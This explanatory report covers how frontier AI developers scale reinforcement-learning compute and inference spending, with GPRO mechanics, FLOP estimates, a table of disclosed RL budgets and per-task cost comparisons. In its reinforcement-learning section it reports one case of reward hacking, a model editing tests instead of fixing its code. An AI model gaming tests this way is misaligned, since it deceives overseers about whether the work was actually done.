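# Scaling Reinforcement-Learning Compute and Inference Spending in Frontier AI Models: The Record and the Bottlenecks

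## How reasoning models are trained and how they use compute

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, which appeared in late 2024, popularized these models, and other leading developers soon built their own. For most of the decade before that, developers improved their models mainly by using more computation, or compute, in one long first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers, finds that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra compute when the models are used.

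### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. The result is called the base model. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, gives one of the fuller public accounts and describes a main pretraining run of 30 trillion tokens on about 8,000 chips. The resulting model had broad knowledge, but its training had not yet specified how it should behave, how to carry out a long task, or how much computation to give a hard problem.

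Reinforcement learning (RL) addresses those gaps. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each complete attempt, called a rollout, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a program, another model or a person, but RL has worked best on tasks with answers that a program can check, for example by comparing a mathematics result with the known answer or running tests on code. Often the grader scores only the final answer. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for correct answers, not for sensible intermediate steps, and that long chains of reasoning emerged anyway.

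Checking has to be fast because RL requires a great many attempts. A robot arm that needs several minutes to put a dish in a dishwasher produces few scores, while proof-checking software can judge many machine-written proofs at once. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) explains that for writing, strategy and other work without an answer key, developers can have a second model grade against a written rubric. Each task also needs an environment, the setting in which the model acts and gets feedback, such as a code repository with tests. Building one that the model cannot exploit is difficult. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well with the grader without doing the task as intended.

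Developers usually combine RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with fine-tuning on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. The model then goes through RL, more fine-tuning on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and another round of RL for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness. Microsoft AI instead began RL on a model with no prior exposure to reasoning traces. It trained three specialists (for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety), merged them by fine-tuning, and finished with a light round of RL. Because pipelines differ, two developers' figures for "RL compute" may not cover the same work.

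### One step of GRPO

Much of the published work on reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO, the older method, trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the same model's other attempts at the same problem. The largest laboratories may well not use GRPO, and Patel and AJ expect them to keep using private versions of PPO.

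A training step begins with a batch of problems. The model attempts each one several times (8 or 16 attempts is common, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64), and the grader scores every rollout. Within each problem's group, the training program then computes

advantage of a rollout = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

The advantage is positive for attempts that score above the group's average and negative for those below it. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, and the program adjusts the parameters to make tokens from better attempts more probable and tokens from worse ones less probable. A cap on the ratio of new to old probabilities discourages large changes, and many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then generates the next batch.

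Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the parameters do not change. The same happens when all eight succeed, because the scores are again identical.

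For right-or-wrong scoring, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from one problem equals the difference between the directions in which its correct and incorrect rollouts would move the parameters, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With k successes in G attempts, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail.

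Unanimous groups, in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, are common. If the model's pass rate on a problem is p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight attempts, that is under 1% at a 50% pass rate and 66% at a 5% pass rate. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a collection with recorded solve rates. The compute used to generate those groups produces no learning. Larger groups help but require more compute. To capture 95% of the signal that a very large group would give, a problem with a 50% pass rate needs 11 attempts and one with a 5% pass rate needs 69.

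Trainers therefore choose problems by difficulty. *DAPO* (2025) samples more problems than the batch needs and discards those the model always or never solves. Microsoft AI first has the model attempt each problem 16 times and drops the problem unless between 5% and 80% of the attempts succeed. It then completes a group of 128 attempts and keeps the group only if the pass rate is between 10% and 80%. A problem may stop being useful as the model improves. In the *DAPO* experiments, the number of problems the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training.

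### Two places to spend compute

RL compute is all the computation used in the RL stage, both to generate attempts and to update the model. The developer pays for it once per model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer requests, so its cost recurs with every request. The two can be scaled separately, but they interact. Earlier models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think longer, according to Epoch AI, and long reasoning became useful only with RL. RL also tends to lengthen the reasoning. Microsoft AI capped each attempt at 8,000 tokens when training began and had raised the cap to 128,000 by the end.

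The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is a longer chain of thought. The model can try an approach, check it and start again, but it generates tokens one at a time, so the user waits longer. Parallel attempts avoid this wait but require a way to choose among the results. A majority vote works when answers are short, and *DeepSeekMath* reports scores for some models from votes over 32 candidates. When a program can score each candidate, the usual method is best-of-N, which makes N attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score from many attempts is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N), so each further attempt adds less than the one before.

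Tools add to the compute a model uses in a different way. A model that can search the web, run code or zoom in on a picture alternates between reasoning and using these tools, and it has to process the text or images they return. A model that works this way is called an agent, and one session can last for hours.

Several agents can also work as a team. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents running a 27-billion-parameter model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including writing fast chip code and formalising a mathematical proof. Agents in a team shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles. The researchers split 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat using 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and it beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they tried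 one. Giving a lone agent more time helped much less. On one task, going from 6 hours to 12 raised the mean score from 52.0 to 52.7.

All 12 tasks had an automatic scorer, the condition under which this kind of spending helps most. Results elsewhere are weaker. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites a comparison in which a higher reasoning setting gave agents equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark.

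### Counting the computation

The common unit for training and inference is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. Two rules of thumb, both in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), cover most estimates:

- generating or reading a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter;
- training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter.

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it must compute gradients for the inputs to each layer as well as for the parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses about 35 billion per token, so its main pretraining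 run took roughly 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Both rules leave out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that lets each token use information from earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text. It is minor for short texts, but the rules can underestimate the compute needed for the long rollouts of recent RL.

In RL, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. A run that trains once on every token it generates therefore uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 10 if a reference model also reads the rollouts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this accounting. Discarding rollouts raises generation's share of the total, because the run generates them but doesn't train on them. For a run that trained an 8-billion-parameter agent only on groups of rollouts with mixed scores, *Divergent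 Paths* (2026) attributes 89% of the FLOP to generation, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning makes a convenient worked example because the company disclosed most of the inputs. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the 14-billion-parameter model learned first by fine-tuning on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. A short RL stage, on mathematics alone, then produced a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Each step used 64 problems with 8 rollouts apiece, and Microsoft kept the model as it stood after 90 steps. Epoch AI estimates the compute as follows:

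90 steps × 64 problems × 8 rollouts × 10,000 tokens ≈ 460 million tokens

6 FLOP × 14 billion parameters × 460 million tokens ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The numbers of steps, problems, rollouts and parameters are disclosed, but Epoch AI estimated the 10,000 tokens per rollout from the visual midpoint of a graph. The factor of 6 covers only the updates. Including generation raises the total to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and also including the reference model, which appears in Microsoft's training formula, raises it to about 6 × 10¹⁹. Microsoft ran the training for at least 125 steps, and these totals exclude the steps it did not use.

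The RL stage was tiny on any of these counts. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than 0.01% of the compute for pretraining, and that DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used about 15,000 times as much as this one. The fine-tuning that came before, on 16 billion tokens, works out to about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, at least twenty times as much as the RL stage. Yet the RL stage raised the model's average score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 63% to 78%. These figures leave out part of the compute behind that gain, since the model had already learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model that Microsoft did not have to train.

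The same rules give the compute needed for the finished model's answers. A 10,000-token answer takes 2 × 14 billion × 10,000, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. By Epoch AI's figure, the whole RL stage used as much compute as about 140,000 such answers, fewer than a popular chatbot gives in a day.

Developers have since moved quickly to far larger RL runs and far more compute per answer. How much further they can go could depend on the returns on each further increase, the supply of good tasks, the engineering, or the money and chips available.

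## How much compute has gone into reinforcement learning

Few developers publish the size of their RL runs, and the makers of the strongest models publish the least. The public record consists of some chip-hour totals, a few ratios from launch events and technical reports, and outside analysts' calculations based on them. A disclosed figure comes from the developer. An estimated figure is an analyst's calculation from partial information, and an inferred figure is calculated from other figures and includes any errors in them.

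### From R1 to o3

DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025, is the best documented of the early reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that its RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of about $1 million. These numbers fit the rule of 8 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and updates combined. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so

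8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On this estimate, the RL stage added about 20% to the pretraining compute.

DeepSeek has since published a lower figure than Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million. The version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 lists 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, for the work that turned V3 into R1. This suggests that Epoch AI's estimate was roughly three times too high. V3 itself had taken 2.788 million hours, so R1 added about 5%.

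Nvidia disclosed a similar total for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model with 253 billion parameters. Its RL stage took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. To convert this to FLOP, Epoch AI took a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that the run used 30% of it:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Nvidia disclosed the chip-hours, but the utilisation is a guess based on pretraining runs. At 10% utilisation, the same hours would yield only 5 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia developed the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the RL stage used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. It used almost as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's RL stage. The percentages differ mainly because Llama 3.1 405B took about twelve times as much compute to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3.

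OpenAI has not given a total for its RL compute, but in a livestream about o3 it showed a graph of scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute, with o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI infers that it measured RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the graph scored about 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

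The absolute amount of RL compute used for o1 and o3 is also a guess. R1's benchmark scores were close to o1's, and if the two models also used similar amounts of RL compute, o3 used a few times 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure may well be higher, because o1 cost much more to run than R1 and was probably a larger model. Epoch AI concluded that RL for o1, and most likely for o3, still used less compute than the largest training runs of the time, which used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

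Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Amodei did not say whether the smaller sums referred to particular models, and his view of other companies' spending was presumably a guess informed by Anthropic's own data. Training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million and used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so $200 million would have bought about 10²⁶ FLOP at the same rate.

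### Catching up with pretraining

Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. Soon afterward, at the July 2025 launch of Grok 4, xAI presented a chart in which the model's RL used as much compute as its pretraining. xAI did not give a total in FLOP. If Grok 4's pretraining was near the 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest runs, its RL stage used more than a hundred times as much compute as R1's, even by Epoch AI's high estimate for R1. That would be an extraordinary increase in six months, and the evidence for it is one launch chart, with no published account of what xAI counted.

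OpenAI took a different route to a high ratio. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, it says, all the gains in OpenAI's flagship models came from post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) and more RL compute. With the base model fixed, each larger RL run would have raised RL's share of total compute. But OpenAI has published no figure for GPT-5's RL stage, and better training data or algorithms may explain part of the improvement. Other companies relied less on RL. SemiAnalysis credits Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger pretraining runs in the same period.

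DeepSeek next disclosed a far smaller budget than xAI's. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's December technical report, puts DeepSeek's budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. The introduction applies that share to post-training as a whole, and the discussion of results applies it to RL. If the comparison is with V3's original pretraining, 10% is about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 270,000 chip-hours, nearly twice what DeepSeek disclosed for R1. The company still considered this low by its competitors' standards, and the report lists too little post-training compute among three reasons why open models had fallen behind closed ones.

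The clearest statement that RL has overtaken pretraining comes from a much smaller developer, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents and trains its own models, called Composer, for it. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, published in early 2026, says Cursor scaled RL "20x further" than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, and "20x further" means twenty times as much, then RL compute for Composer 1 was about 5% of pretraining compute. That is about the same ratio as for R1, and it rose to more than one in a few months.

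Cursor did not state the size of the base model, so the ratio cannot be converted to FLOP. A ratio above one is easier to reach with a small base model than with a very large one. If DeepSeek had used as much compute for RL as for V3's pretraining, for example, the RL stage would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of 10²⁶.

Composer 2.5, from May 2026, appears to have gone further. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that a graphic at the launch attributed about 85% of the model's total compute to Cursor's own training. That would be between five and six times the compute Moonshot used to train the base model. The 85% is an upper limit for RL because it includes the additional pretraining Cursor did before RL. The figure also comes from a second-hand account of the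 graphic.

Cursor's position was also unusual because it could start from a model that another company had already paid to pretrain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes its next model, a much larger one that it is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor will then have to pay for pretraining too, so the share that goes to RL could fall.

### The models of 2026

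The leading American developers have disclosed little about RL in their newest models. OpenAI named RL among its "big bets" in the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, alongside pretraining and alignment, but gave no compute figure for any of them. No figure is known for Google's Gemini 4 or for the Grok models after Grok 4 either.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a statement by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. That total is also an upper limit on the compute those models used for RL. The figure was released with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published a curve of the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models in December 2026, a month after OpenAI published its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a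 base model predicts text. As Kaplan points out, it does not depend on RL, so neither curve gives any information about the RL stage.

That total includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic. RL for most of these models therefore took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, or less than about $200 million at the rate DeepSeek paid for V3. Because the statement covers only "most" models, it is consistent with a higher total for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, two of Anthropic's strongest models, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to the post. We also can't tell from this upper limit how Anthropic divided the compute between pretraining and RL.

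Estimates of whole companies' spending suggest a much larger role for RL. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their compute. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. Post-training and RL would then receive about eight times as much compute as pretraining, up from about a thirteenth as much.

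These percentages are an outsider's estimates for two private companies, and the figures for the later quarters are the least certain. Their direction agrees with what DeepSeek and Cursor have disclosed. They are also compatible with Anthropic's ceiling, which applies to the training of a single model, while a company's total covers experiments, abandoned runs and every model in development. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that finding out which problems and scoring methods work might take far more compute than the final training run, and that even fairly open developers disclosed nothing about that compute. The eight-to-one ratio should therefore not be applied to any released model. Companies could soon provide better numbers themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three kinds of data meant to inform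 the public.

Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek has continued to describe its methods in detail. *DeepSeek V4*, its 2026 report, describes a larger model, V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. That works out to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's pretraining compute. The report explains each stage of post-training but gives no compute budget for any of them. If RL took 10% as much compute as pretraining, the share DeepSeek gave for V3.2, it would have used about 10²⁴ FLOP, but there is no evidence that the share stayed the same.

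| Model | Date | Compute for RL | Compared with pretraining | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 147,000 chip-hours | about 5% | hours disclosed, share inferred |
| DeepSeek-R1, outside estimate | 2025 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% | estimated by Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | 140,000 chip-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | under 1% | hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
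| o3 | 2025 | ten times o1 | unknown | ratio disclosed, meaning inferred |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2025 | 4 to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% | estimated |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no total | about equal | disclosed in a chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | more than 10% | share disclosed, FLOP inferred |
| Composer 1.5 | early 2026 | no total | more than 100%, for all post-training | disclosed |
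| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | no total | at most five to six times | inferred from a second-hand report |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10²⁶ FLOP, with pretraining included | unknown | ceiling disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | no total | unknown | not disclosed |

### What counts as RL compute

The entries in this table do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's figure for R1 matches a total that includes generating the rollouts, but its figure for Phi-4-reasoning-plus does not. For R1's 2 trillion tokens, the total could range from about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the updates alone to 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP with generation and a reference model. This gap of less than a factor of two is small compared with the other differences.

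A calculation of RL compute from the model's parameters and the tokens in its rollouts leaves out the work that surrounds the rollouts, such as grading and monitoring. V4 itself grades tasks that a simple program cannot check, and each judgment requires it to generate more text. Lambert names model-based graders as one reason RL at the leading companies uses far more compute than smaller runs would suggest. Monitoring chains of thought also takes compute, and OpenAI put this overhead at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

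Preparing tasks also takes compute. For one group of tasks in V3.2's training, DeepSeek had an agent write problems along with programs to check the answers. It then kept only the problems that the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. Making 100 attempts at each of the 4,417 problems it kept would have required more than 440,000 rollouts, not counting those for the problems it rejected. A developer could reasonably record this compute as RL, data preparation or research.

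Training through specialist models makes it even harder to decide what counts as RL compute. For V3.2, DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train separate models in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. These models produced training data for the final model, which then went through thousands of RL steps. Counting only the final model's RL would omit the RL used to train the specialists.

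With V4, DeepSeek replaced that last RL stage with a method called on-policy distillation. The final model still writes its own attempts, as it would in RL, but no grader scores them. More than ten specialist models act as teachers, and training moves the final model's probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant teacher. The computation resembles RL in that one model generates text, others read it, and a training program updates the first. Counting only the stages called RL would therefore show a drop between V3.2 and V4, even if DeepSeek used more compute for this kind of training. Lambert reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models use the same approach, so the problem extends beyond DeepSeek.

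Reported compute can leave out even more RL when a model is fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, about 0.2% of the total and worth $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. That post-training transferred reasoning ability from models in the R1 series. The 5,000 hours evidently exclude the RL that produced this ability, since DeepSeek's figure for R1 is about thirty times as high.

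Llama-Nemotron Ultra learned from reasoning generated by R1, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus learned from reasoning generated by o3-mini. Both models had small RL stages, which shows that a developer may need little extra RL once it can use a strong reasoning model's output. These small stages are poor evidence of what it took to train the first strong reasoning models, so Epoch AI cautions against judging the size of an RL run from a model's benchmark scores.

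## How much is spent on answering a single request

Spending on answers is easier to track than RL compute because customers pay by the token, and outside testers can buy the same service and count the tokens it uses. These figures are customer prices, so they include the developer's margin and only loosely reflect the underlying compute.

### Tokens, prices and finished tasks

A claim that AI has become cheaper or dearer to run may refer to the number of tokens in an answer, the price of each token or the cost of a finished task. Token counts and prices can move in opposite directions, and the cost of a task depends on both:

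cost of a task = tokens written × output price + new tokens read × input price + re-read tokens × cached price

Reading matters to the cost of a request because an agent works in turns and needs the whole session so far at each turn. Providers therefore store the results of processing earlier text and charge less when the model uses that text again. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, lists GPT-6 Astra's launch prices as $50 per million tokens written and $10 per million new tokens read, with a 90% discount on tokens read again.

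If each turn adds c tokens to a session and the model rereads the whole session at every turn, it reads about c × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n turns, which grows with the square of n. On a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If every turn added the same amount of text for both models, Fable would take two and a half times as many turns as Astra but read about six times as many tokens (1,830c compared with 300c).

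A developer can offset the cost of longer answers by lowering prices. At its highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that a task cost only 20% more, $3.76 instead of $3.14. Anthropic had cut the price of re-reading from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which saved about $1.40 a task.

Token prices both rose and fell during 2026. The software developer Simon Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, noted that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token in April as GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 once he allowed for its new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens raises the cost even if the listed price stays the same. By November prices were falling again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable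 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Longer answers, cheaper results

In 2025 Epoch AI compared how many tokens models with different release dates wrote in response to the same benchmark questions. Responses from reasoning models grew about fivefold a year, while those from other models roughly doubled each year. The fivefold trend covers a short period, since o1 appeared only in late 2024. The trends also don't account for differences in models' scores, so they show how much developers let models write rather than how many tokens a given result required.

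Models now use fewer tokens to reach the same score. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort solved about 27% of the problems and generated 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort solved the same share with 5 million tokens.

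The widest gap in dollar cost appears on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later estimated the cost at about $4,500 a puzzle; it had to estimate because OpenAI never sold that version. With six attempts at each puzzle, the same preview scored 75.7% using 1/172 of the compute. A year after the o3 result, ARC Prize recorded a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle, about 1/390 of the estimated cost of the 1,024-attempt run. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has since reached 98.5% on the original puzzles, but it did not give a cost per puzzle at the launch.

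Newer models do not always generate more tokens than older ones. On coding tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also differ. In September 2026, Astra and Fable 5.1 scored the same on Artificial Analysis' main index, but Astra generated 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 78,000. A single growth rate for all developers would hide this difference.

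### Effort settings and Pro tiers

Users of the leading models can choose how much work the model does before it answers by changing what developers call the effort setting. A higher setting can lengthen the chain of thought, and in agents it also adds turns. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, averaged 76, 91 and 103 turns per task on long office projects at its three highest settings.

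The fullest public comparison uses the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. In the fifth version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its tasks range from factual questions to scientific research in a computer terminal, so an average cost per task mixes very short jobs with very long ones. On this version, the company measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at all five of its effort settings:

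| Effort setting of GPT-6 Astra | Index score | Tokens written for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

The average task on OpenAI's Astra cost $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max. The model wrote 5.3 times as many tokens at max as at low, and the cost was 4.4 times as high. Going from low to medium effort raised the score by nine points, while the last step up to max added two points and doubled the time. It is unclear from these results whether more spending keeps helping on harder work, since many of these tasks leave little room for improvement once the model has the answer.

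Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring model on the index in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score of 65 at max effort, at $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task. The average task cost more than four times as much as with GPT-6 Astra, even though Fable's tokens were 20% cheaper. Over the whole index, Fable generated 275 million tokens, five times as many as Astra, and processed 28.3 billion input tokens, seventeen times as many.

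Those totals also imply that input tokens made up about a third or more of each model's bill. Fable's output tokens cost $11,000 at $40 per million. Even if all its input had been billed at the cached price of $0.20 per million, it would have added about $5,700, a third of the total. The same calculation for Astra, with 1.68 billion input tokens at $1 per million, gives 38%. The true shares must be higher because some of the input was not cached and cost far more.

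Fable's lower settings cost less but are still expensive by OpenAI's standards. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cost of $4.47 per task for that earlier model at low effort, with a score of 38. Its most expensive setting cost 2.9 times as much, or about $13. The second-highest setting had the best score, 50, which was one point higher than the score at max.

Each of these costs depends on the tasks tested as well as the model. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at launch, on an earlier version of the index, the average task cost $0.82 at low effort and $3.26 at max. The later figures are nearly twice as high, although the model and its token prices were the same, because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder and longer ones. Costs per task are therefore comparable only when they come from the same set of tasks.

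OpenAI sells a Pro version of Astra, above the ordinary settings, to subscribers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. OpenAI listed no token price for it at launch, and without a price or a token count, we can't tell how much more compute it uses per answer. A high price does not necessarily mean more tokens, since OpenAI also sells a fast mode that costs twice as much per token in exchange for up to twice the speed.

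Running many agents at once raises spending much further. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tested Astra before its release and put the cost of one agent at about $6 an hour:

33 tokens per second × 3,600 seconds × $50 per million tokens ≈ $5.94

This excludes the charge for reading. The testers often ran 20 to 50 agents in parallel under one main agent, which comes to $120 to $300 an hour at the same rate. Other users' bills are of a similar order. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, ran up $1.3 million in a month with 100 coding agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is $13,000 per agent, or about $18 an hour if they worked around the clock. The article also gives an optimised figure of $300,000, or about $4 an hour per agent.

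### The same work for less

The cost of reaching a given score fell quickly during 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, in late September, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that it scored one point below Astra and cost $0.72 per task instead of $3.26. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of its cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). With Astra at $6.24 per task, that is a little under $1.

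GPT-6.1 Sol also shows that token counts are a poor guide to cost. It wrote 10% to 30% more tokens than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, but cost 31% less per task at max effort. List prices were unchanged except that the discount on re-read text rose from 90% to 95%. When a task involves a lot of re-reading, that change can outweigh the cost of longer answers.

It is unclear how much of the decline reflects lower compute. A cheaper model may have fewer active parameters, run on better hardware or be sold at a thinner margin, and OpenAI does not disclose its models' sizes. Fewer tokens from the same model would mean less compute, but token counts are a poor measure of compute across different models unless the compute per token is also known.

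A request can also take less time without costing less. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen. In OpenAI's simulations of how long the work would take, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's did at the time. On the Intelligence Index, Astra cost about 60% more per task at max effort, and on coding tasks it cost about 15% more despite using a third of the tokens. The OSWorld result therefore shows that Astra saves time, and perhaps compute, but not necessarily money.

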